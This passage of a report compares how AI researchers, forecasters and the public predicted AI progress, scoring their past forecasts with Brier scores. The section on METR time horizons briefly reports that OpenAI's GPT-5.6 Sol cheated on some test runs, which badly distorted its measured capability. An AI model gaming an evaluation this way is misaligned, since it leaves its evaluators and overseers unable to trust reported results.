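3. **Match the answer format.** If one group gave probabilities and the other agreed or disagreed, count how many people in the first group were above 50%.
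4. **Treat "never" the same way.** The AIMS survey's median of two years to AGI left out Americans who answered "never", while the researchers' 2047 date included such answers.
5. **Compare whole distributions.** Two groups with the same median can differ greatly in how many people expect the event very soon or not at all.

### Walsh's survey of 2017

In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, Toby Walsh gave the same question and answer options to 200 authors from AI conferences, 101 robotics experts and 548 non-expert readers of The Conversation, a news website written mainly by academics. He defined HLMI as a computer that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Respondents chose when the probability of HLMI would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, from options that included "after 2100" and "never".

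| Chance of HLMI | Non-experts' median | AI experts' median | Robotics experts' median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2026 | 2035 | 2033 |
| 50% | 2039 | 2061 | 2065 |
| 90% | 2060 | 2109 | 2118 |

The non-experts gave earlier dates and also seemed more certain of them. Their 10% and 90% dates were 34 years apart, compared with 74 years for AI experts and 85 for robotics experts, a difference the 50% dates alone would not have shown. However, the experts' 90% dates of 2109 and 2118 are more precise than the answers allow, because "after 2100" had no end date. It is safer to say only that these dates fell after 2100.

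Although the experts and non-experts answered matching questions, the non-experts were not typical of the public. They found the survey through an article about a program that had beaten top poker players. The article also discussed a study of jobs at risk of automation. On the site that published it, 85% of readers had a degree. People who finish such an article and then answer questions about AI may expect more of it than most people do, and the news of the poker victory probably raised their expectations further.

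### A German comparison of 71 predictions

In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) compared 1,100 German adults with 119 academic AI experts, most of them working in Germany. Each person rated 15 statements, drawn at random from 71, about what AI would do or be like in ten years. They used a six-point scale from "will not happen" to "will happen", which the researchers converted to a range from −100% to +100%.

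These percentages are positions on a scale with 0 in the middle, not probabilities, so the experts' average of +25% means they leaned slightly towards "will happen". The public's average was +13%. The groups largely agreed about which developments were more likely than others (a correlation of 0.73), but the public rated 21 of the 71 as more likely than the experts did.

| In ten years, AI … | Public | Experts |
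|---|---|---|
| is more intelligent than humans | +18 | −6 |
| has its own consciousness | −11 | −52 |
| independently writes scientific articles | +44 | +19 |
| independently drives cars | +69 | +60 |
| carries out medical diagnoses | +47 | +79 |
| teaches students | +24 | +67 |
| improves our health | +20 | +69 |
| acts according to moral concepts | −32 | +11 |

Differences on single statements are imprecise because only about 25 experts rated each one (119 × 15/71). Individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 67 points, so the margin of error for a difference between the groups is 1.96 × 67 × √(1/25 + 1/232) ≈ 28 points. The true margin is probably somewhat smaller, because that standard deviation also includes differences between statements. Even so, the 24-point gap on whether AI will be more intelligent than humans could be partly or wholly due to chance. The gaps on teaching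 and health are much too large to be due to chance.

### LEAP's public sample

LEAP asks its experts and about 1,400 members of the US public the same questions, with written rules for deciding the outcome and rewards for accuracy. Most of the public sample had already put considerable effort into earlier research projects. Murphy and colleagues added more older Republicans and more people without a college education, then weighted the answers to match the US population by age, income, education, party and other traits. Weighting can't correct for participants taking forecasting more seriously than most people do. The median participant spent 29 minutes on each of the first three surveys.

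| Forecast (medians, except the last row) | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| US work hours assisted by generative AI in 2030 | 10% | 18% |
| US ride-hailing trips in driverless cars in 2030 | 12% | 20% |
| Best AI score by the end of 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems | 50% | 75% |
| Sales of newly approved US drugs that come from AI-discovered drugs, 2027 | 2.5% | 1.6% |
| The same share in 2040 | 15% | 25% |
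| Year AI completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2037 | 2030 |
| AI's impact on society by 2040 (mean, on a scale up to 10) | 7.25 | 8.06 |

The last two rows come from the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the spring 2026 survey, and the others are from 2025. On the impact scale, 7 is a "technology of the decade" such as credit cards and 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity. Each level is a much larger impact than the one below, so the gap of 0.81 is bigger than it looks. But the scale measures AI's effect on society, not when AI will match humans.

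In the first three surveys, the public expected less progress than experts on 71% of 68 forecasts, more on 21%, and about the same on 9%. Murphy and colleagues compared whole distributions using Cliff's δ. Across all possible pairs of one expert and one member of the public, δ is the share in which the expert's forecast is higher minus the share in which it is lower. For work hours, δ was 0.29. If there were no ties, the expert expected more AI use in 64.5% of pairs and the member of the public in 35.5%, even though the medians differ by nearly a factor of two.

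The drug forecasts also show why it matters to compare forecasts for the same date. The public expected a larger share than experts did in 2027 but a smaller one in 2040. The public's median forecast rose sixfold over those 13 years, compared with nearly sixteenfold for the experts.

The software forecasts have a similar pattern. For the end of 2026, the public's median for the longest tasks AI could do with 80% success was 3 hours, close to the experts' 3.4. But the public's median date for reaching 8 hours was 2037. Going from 3 to 8 hours takes 1.4 doublings, so the public's medians imply one doubling about every seven years, while the experts' imply one about every three. These rates are approximate, because the median answers to the two questions may have come from different people. Still, the public and the experts seem to disagree much less about where AI will be in a few months than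 about how quickly it will improve after that.

On LEAP's question about three scenarios for 2030, the public predicted on average that 26% of the panel would choose "rapid", while the experts predicted 23%. titotal doubts that the public understood the question, which was three and a half pages long, and at least one superforecaster admitted misreading it. A three-point gap on a question this easy to misread is weak evidence about timelines.

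### Do labels make the public's dates earlier?

These studies suggest that the public expects AI sooner than experts do when a question uses an undefined term, and later when it asks about something measurable. In 2023, Americans who were given no definition of AGI expected it in a median of two years. When LEAP asked about software tasks of a stated length and success rate, the public gave a date seven years later than the experts did.

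A plausible cause of this pattern is that people may hear "human-level AI" and think of a chatbot that already writes better than they do, or of AI in a film. A question about the percentage of work hours leaves less to imagine and usually includes a current figure to start from.

But several results don't fit. Walsh defined HLMI, and the non-experts still gave earlier dates. In Germany, the public was more confident than the experts about fairly concrete developments such as self-driving cars and AI-written scientific articles, but much less confident about the vague claim that AI would "improve our health". Most Swedes who were asked about "all types of jobs" said that AI would never do them all. LEAP's impact scale is very broad, yet the public's answers were lower than the experts'.

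In the German data, the gap between public and expert expectations may depend more on how threatening a statement sounds than on how concrete it is. The seven statements on which the public's expectations most exceeded the experts' included AI destroying humanity, escaping human control, causing loneliness and making society lazy. The experts' expectations most exceeded the public's on statements that included AI being humorous, improving health and creating jobs. This explanation has exceptions too, since the experts were also much more likely to expect AI to favour certain groups of people.

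The public also used less of the scale than the experts did. Both groups leaned towards "will not happen" for the statement that AI will destroy humanity, but the public's average was −20 and the experts' was −76. People who are unsure tend to choose answers near the middle, which makes them appear to expect unlikely developments more than experts do and likely ones less.

Time could account for some of the difference between studies. Most of the surveys in which the public gave earlier dates are from 2017 to 2023, while LEAP began in 2025. Between the 2016 and December 2024 surveys, AI researchers' date for HLMI moved from 2061 to 2042. If the readers in Walsh's survey had kept their 2039 date throughout, almost all of the gap would have disappeared because the experts changed their minds, whatever the wording. (The researchers' definition was also stricter than Walsh's, so the real gap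 might have closed completely.)

The samples also differed. Walsh's non-experts came to the survey through an article about AI, whereas LEAP mostly recruited people who had taken part in long research projects. LEAP also showed its panellists past data, including an estimate that AI assisted 2% of work hours. A later version of the study behind that estimate implied about 4%. People who know little about a subject may stay close to the first number they see, so the 2% figure could have lowered the public's forecasts more than the experts'.

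Carelessness seems a less likely explanation for LEAP's results. Murphy and colleagues compared members of the public who had forecast accurately in other studies with those who had not, and neither group consistently expected more AI progress than the other.

An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would survey experts and the public in the same month and randomly assign people in each group to one of three questions: when AGI will arrive, with no definition given; when AGI as LEAP defines it will arrive; or when AI will complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success. If labels are the explanation, the public should give earlier dates than the experts for the first question and later dates for the third. If the public gives later dates for all three, the older results probably reflect when the surveys were done or who took them.

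### Why agreeing with experts is not calibration

If lay people and experts gave identical answers to a well-matched question, that would show only that they held the same beliefs. Experts can all be wrong, so calibration has to be measured against what later happens.

By mid-2025, 38 questions from the tournament on threats to humanity, which began in 2022, had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and that both did much better than educated members of the public. But specialists and superforecasters also underestimated AI progress. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that specialists had given only a 21% chance, and superforecasters 9%, to the result that AI went on to achieve on one mathematics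 benchmark.

The comparison also depends on which experts are chosen. LEAP's superforecasters predicted that driverless cars would provide 8% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030, while the public predicted 12% and the other experts predicted 20%. Until the 2030 figure is known, a difference from either expert group's forecast doesn't show that the public was too optimistic or too pessimistic.

People can disagree on every question and all be well calibrated. Suppose ten of 20 milestones are reached. One forecaster gives every milestone a 50% chance. Another gives a 90% chance to ten milestones, nine of which are reached, and a 10% chance to the other ten, one of which is reached. The two forecasters differ by 40 percentage points on every milestone and both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second one's forecasts would have helped people decide which milestones to prepare for.

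## How past forecasts of AI progress have turned out

The two forecasters of 20 milestones were equally well calibrated, but one was far more informative, and a *Brier score* shows by how much. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed it in 1950 for grading weather forecasts. It is the mean squared difference between the probabilities a person states and what happens:

B = ((p₁ − o₁)² + … + (pₙ − oₙ)²) / n

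Here pᵢ is the probability the person gave to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. The forecaster who answered 50% every time scores 0.25, because each squared error is 0.5² whether or not the event happens. The forecaster who answered 90% or 10% had 18 squared errors of 0.1² and two of 0.9², so the score is (18 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81) / 20 = 0.09.

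Because the errors are squared, people get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Someone who thinks an event has a 70% chance, and says so, can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Claiming to be certain would worsen the expected score to 0.30, because it carries a 30% risk of the maximum penalty of 1.

A *calibration curve* shows whether a forecaster is overconfident or underconfident. To draw one, researchers group the forecasts by stated probability and plot the share of events in each group that happened. If the forecaster is perfectly calibrated, every point falls on the diagonal. If only 60% of the events a person called 90% likely happen, that point falls well below the diagonal, and the person was overconfident. Each point needs to be based on dozens of forecasts to be reliable.

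### Three forecasts from the AI Digest survey

Few surveys about AI collect probabilities for events only a year away. AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, ran one such survey between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes its questions, which were all about the end of 2025. For several of them, respondents estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise the risk ratings it gave its own models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 30% for help with biological and other weapons, and 65% for the ability to act autonomously.

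Epoch AI, which scored the survey with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, counts all three as having happened. The medians therefore have a Brier score of (0.4² + 0.7² + 0.35²) / 3 = 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time.

This poor score depends heavily on the weapons question, whose outcome is debatable. OpenAI replaced its rating system in April 2025, and a month later Binksmith and colleagues expected the question to end without a clear answer. Without that question, the score would be (0.4² + 0.35²) / 2 = 0.14, much better than guessing.

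Even with the outcomes settled, three questions are too few to show whether the group was well calibrated. Each probability was given for only one event, so each point on the calibration curve can only be at 0% or 100%. If the three probabilities were exactly right and the events were independent, the chance of all three happening would be 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.65 ≈ 12%. The events were probably not independent, because more capable models would tend to raise every rating at once. If they were as strongly correlated as possible, the chance would be 30%, so a well-calibrated group could easily have got this result.

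### The rest of the survey

The 421 respondents were mostly people who followed AI Digest on X or read its newsletter. Nearly three quarters had some professional or academic experience in AI, though rarely more than five years. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. They were far more confident of rapid progress than the AI researchers in any AI Impacts survey.

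Besides the risk ratings, they forecast five benchmark scores, the combined revenue of three AI companies, and the share of Americans who would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem. They could also add a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome.

| End of 2025 | Value when asked | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges containing the outcome |
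|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
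| Americans naming technology as the top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

The median was close on most benchmarks, much too low on Cybench and revenue, and too high on public concern. (Epoch AI raised the OSWorld outcome from 66.3% after publishing its analysis, so the last figure in that row may be out of date.)

The FrontierMath forecast looks like the most accurate, partly by luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 24% on FrontierMath, where the previous best was 2%. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast was around 30 points too low before the announcement and around 10 points too high after it. People seem to have based their forecasts on the latest result, and the combined median fell between those two medians.

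The organisers told respondents that the best score on Cybench was 35%, but Binksmith and colleagues later learned that a US government institute had already measured 45%. The median respondent expected a rise of 27 points, to 62%, which was 20 points too low. The same rise from 45% would have given 72%, so the wrong starting point could account for about half of the error. Some respondents had also thought that companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because they might attract scrutiny.

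The revenue question had a similar problem, because its $4.7 billion figure included OpenAI's revenue from August. The true total by the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth of 3.4 times (16 / 4.7), which would have given about $22 billion from the correct figure. Revenue grew by about 4.8 times, so even with that correction, people who expected machines to outperform every worker within a few years underestimated the next year's AI revenue by more than $8 billion.

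Overall, about 77% of the 80% ranges contained the outcome, which is close to the 80% expected under perfect calibration. However, the 906 ranges covered only seven outcomes, so they are far from 906 independent tests. If revenue had been $20 billion, many of the ranges that missed would presumably have been right. Fewer than 40% of the people who answered each question gave a usable range, and they may have been more careful than the rest.

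Epoch AI also compared the benchmark forecasts of people who expected HLMI by 2030 with those of people who expected it later. The later group had a slightly better average score (0.059 against −0.014, where higher is better), but the difference is tiny on a leaderboard that ran from about −6 to 2, and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). A year of benchmark results therefore did not show which group had the better timeline. The comparison is also weak evidence about real sceptics, because nine in ten respondents expected HLMI by 2040 and most of the later group expected it in the 2030s.

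### The 2022 tournament

Forecasters who predicted further ahead did worse on AI. Between June and October 2022, 169 specialists and superforecasters took part in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament on threats to humanity. By mid-2025, several of its AI questions had answers.

| Result reached by mid-2025 | Superforecasters' probability | Specialists' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
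| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On the Olympiad, the superforecasters' error gives a Brier score of 0.977² ≈ 0.95, close to the worst possible, and the specialists' gives 0.84. The benchmark rows have to be judged differently, because each threshold was chosen afterwards to match AI's actual result. If the figures are the chances of a score at least that high, a well-calibrated forecaster would average about 50% over many such questions. Both groups were far below that, but the four results depend on the same general progress in AI, so they are closer to one test than to four independent ones.

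The specialists came closer than the superforecasters on AI, but they may have expected more change from every technology. On green technology, the specialists' forecasts were further off. The Forecasting Research Institute found that hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while climate specialists had forecast $3.50 and superforecasters $4.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the specialists had forecast 600,000 and the superforecasters 320,000. The AI and climate specialists were different people, so these results don't show that any individual was too credulous, but they do show why superforecasters could match the specialists' accuracy over all 38 questions despite being much too cautious about AI.

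Individuals were also no more accurate than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, which suits both rules. The median of everybody's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. This gave weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule.

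Taking the median or average of several forecasts can reduce error. Suppose two people give 30% and 90% to an event that happens. Their Brier scores are 0.49 and 0.01, an average of 0.25, but their average forecast of 60% scores a better 0.16. Pooling can't remove an error that everyone shares, though, and nearly everyone who forecast AI progress erred in the same direction.

### What AI researchers expected in 2016

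The 2016 AI Impacts survey asked researchers about 32 narrower tasks as well as HLMI. In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (2023), Patrick Levermore judged that ten of these tasks had become feasible by early 2023, while the researchers' median answers implied nine. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. The score would have been 0.26 if every date had been 1.5 times as distant, and 0.29 if every date had been closer by the same factor.

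So the researchers had the overall pace about right, but they were much worse at predicting which tasks AI would achieve first. If ten of the 32 tasks had been achieved, someone who knew that total in advance but nothing about the individual tasks could have given each one a 31% chance and also scored about 0.21. The researchers didn't know the total, but their knowledge of the individual tasks evidently added little.

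The table compares some of the dates in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018), the main paper on the survey, with what has happened since.

| Task | 50% date given in 2016 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 | Not reached by that date |
| Translate about as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 | Reached by that date |
| Write a high-school essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | Reached by about 2023 |
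| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | About 2050 | Reached more than 20 years early |
| Devise and prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals | About 2060 | Proofs more than 30 years early; choice of theorems less clear |

In December 2025, a system built by the company Axiom solved all 12 problems in that year's Putnam competition, although it took longer than the students were allowed. In November 2026, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The 2016 milestone also required AI to come up with the theorems itself, so proving a conjecture that a person stated doesn't meet that condition.

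People overestimated AI's progress on laundry and underestimated its progress on mathematics, as one would expect if they assumed that the same tasks are hard for people and machines.

LEAP's panellists had much more recent evidence but still did not expect AI to advance this quickly in mathematics. In 2025, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. AI produced a solution to one of these problems, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026.

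As a forecast for 2040, 60% scores a respectable 0.4² = 0.16, but it doesn't show how soon the expert expected the solution within those 15 years. If the 60% were spread evenly from mid-2025 to the end of 2040, only about 6% would fall before the end of 2026. A forecaster can therefore score well on a deadline and still be very surprised by the timing.

Forecasts of progress on FrontierMath were also too low. LEAP's experts expected a best score of 75% by the end of 2030. The public expected 50%, only nine points above the best score at the end of 2025. AI has since passed both figures.

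### The eight-hour task

LEAP has also asked when AI will reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours on software tasks, a milestone that METR measures directly. The median answers in spring 2026 were 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

Forecasts for the end of 2026 can be checked sooner. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.5 hours among superforecasters, 3.4 among experts and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. That already exceeded the public's median and was within half an hour of the other two, with almost eight months of the year left.

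The experts' median would have been right only if growth had almost stopped. At a rate of doubling every 129 days, 3.1 hours in early May becomes about 11 hours by the end of December. Even at METR's original pace of doubling every seven months, it becomes nearly 7 hours. Anyone who answered before 8 May didn't have the new figure, which may explain much of the error.

It is less certain whether AI has now reached a time horizon of eight hours. The estimate of about nine hours for late 2026 comes from a general index of ability, not from timed tasks. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much the horizons depend on METR's estimates of human working times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons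 themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Applying that factor to the nine-hour estimate gives a range of roughly 4 to 21 hours. For Mythos Preview, the upper end is about 7 hours, so that May 2026 model probably fell short of eight. The best models of late 2026 have probably reached eight hours, but the uncertainty is wide enough that they may not have.

Cheating also makes a model's time horizon harder to estimate. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, its estimated horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted runs in which the model cheated as failures, about 71 hours if it excluded them, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Metavert reports that METR considered none of these figures robust. Only five of the 228 tasks in the test took people 16 hours or longer.

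METR responded with a new version in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new version adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some abilities are still growing exponentially. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present METR's evidence from public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and warn that these abilities are becoming harder to measure. The change of test also makes LEAP's forecasts harder to score, because panellists were looking at the older version when they gave their dates.

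If AI reaches the milestone in 2026 or early 2027, the superforecasters' median forecast will have been a year or two too late, the experts' three or four, and the public's about ten. That would not prove the forecasters were badly calibrated, because someone whose median was 2030 might reasonably have given 2026 a 20% chance.

### Predictions that came too early

Forecasts since 2016 have mostly underestimated AI progress, at least on tests and in mathematics, while older forecasts tended to overestimate it. In 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, 29 years after that deadline. The theorem arguably took until 2026. In 1965, Simon went further and wrote that within 20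 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

Bold claims by famous people are easy to remember, so they may give a distorted idea of what the field thought. Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, collected more typical opinions by polling 67 British and American computer scientists, and published the results in 1973. Hardly any expected a machine with adult human intelligence within ten years. Most of the rest divided fairly evenly between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50. The 20-year forecasts had proved wrong by the early 1990s, and the 50-year forecasts by the early 2020s, unless today's chatbots count as having adult human intelligence. The forecasts of more than 50 years could still prove right.

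In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala reviewed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. Over a third placed it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, regardless of the decade. Experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, and both looked much like the predictions that had already failed. This is a reason to be suspicious of any forecast in that range, including the 2042 date that AI researchers gave for HLMI in December 2024, which was about 17 years away.

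But the record of past predictions is biased, however carefully researchers collect it. Until human-level AI exists, a prediction of its date can be proven wrong only by being too early. Suppose human-level AI arrives in 2035. A list of failed predictions compiled in 2026 would include those for 1985 but not those for 2100, even though the predictions for 2100 would turn out to be further off.

Many narrower milestones have now been reached, so forecasts of them can prove either too early or too late. Chess and laundry came later than predicted, while the Olympiad and research mathematics came earlier. The list of human-level predictions is good evidence that confident early dates deserve caution, but because it is one-sided, it isn't evidence that AI generally arrives later than people think.

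### From benchmarks to nearly all tasks

The 2022 tournament provided an approximate test of whether people who forecast the next few years accurately are also better judges of when AI will match humans at nearly everything. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of long-term risks and found correlations near zero, none statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants did not give distinctly higher or lower risk estimates than the least accurate quarter.

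That result concerns the probability of disasters by 2100, not the date of HLMI, and only some of the questions were about AI. A correlation of zero means that neither side was more accurate over three years, not that all long-term views are equally good. The AI Digest survey found a similar pattern for HLMI dates. People who expected HLMI by 2030 scored almost the same on their benchmark forecasts as people who expected it later.

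One reason is that a long-range forecast depends on judgements that short-range questions don't test. Lifland and Erdil, for example, both accept that AI is improving quickly on benchmarks, so benchmark questions could hardly distinguish their views. A survey would need questions about what they disagree on, such as how AI performs in ordinary jobs.

Recent AI models have done less well on ordinary work than on benchmarks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, though Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were at the top of its general index of AI ability. In METR's November tests, according to Newsroom America, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical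 arguments.

Even within software, a forecaster can extend a trend correctly but misjudge what it means. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the time horizons of 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Correctly forecasting the rise from 3 to 30 minutes would have shown less insight into AI's abilities than a tenfold increase suggests.

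*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, could be early, late or on time, depending on whether one measures how fast AI is improving or how much of a researcher's work it can reliably do. It describes AI speeding up its own development until it far surpasses people. Zvi points out that METR's estimate of a roughly twofold acceleration at Anthropic puts actual progress several months ahead of the scenario. Naam finds that the scenario overstates, by a factor of more than 100, the length of real research tasks that AI can complete with 80% success, but accepts that part of this gap comes from comparing a benchmark scale with messier work.

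Scores on short-term forecasts can show that a forecaster has misjudged the pace of AI progress. A superforecaster who gave AI a 2.3% chance of Mathematical Olympiad gold by 2025 probably misjudged how fast AI was improving in general, and should move their later dates somewhat earlier. How much earlier depends on why they were wrong. Someone who expected slow progress across all of AI should revise their dates more than someone who expected fast progress everywhere except in mathematical proof.

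One tournament question is closer to this report's subject. Participants forecast whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who writes about advanced AI, would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists 9%. If he does, their Brier scores will be very poor, at 0.98 and 0.83. If he doesn't, their scores will be excellent, at 0.0001 and 0.0081. Although a bad score on one such question can greatly damage a forecaster's reputation, a good score is hardly enough to establish one.

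### Whether anyone has scored the public

The Forecasting Research Institute scored one group of lay people, a sample of educated members of the public, on questions from the 2022 tournament. They scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which in a normal distribution is about the third percentile. The questions covered weapons, energy and climate as well as AI, so the score doesn't show how well the group forecast AI alone. The group was also better educated than the public as a whole.

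LEAP's public sample is more representative, but most of its questions don't resolve until 2027, 2030 or 2040. The public's forecast of a 3-hour horizon by the end of 2026 is one of the few that have already failed, and the superforecasters and experts will probably prove only slightly less wrong.

Most ordinary polls did not ask for probabilities, so nobody can calculate Brier scores for them. Some Americans guessed in 2023 that AGI was two years away. That date has passed, but whether they were right depends on what counts as AGI, and they were not given a definition.
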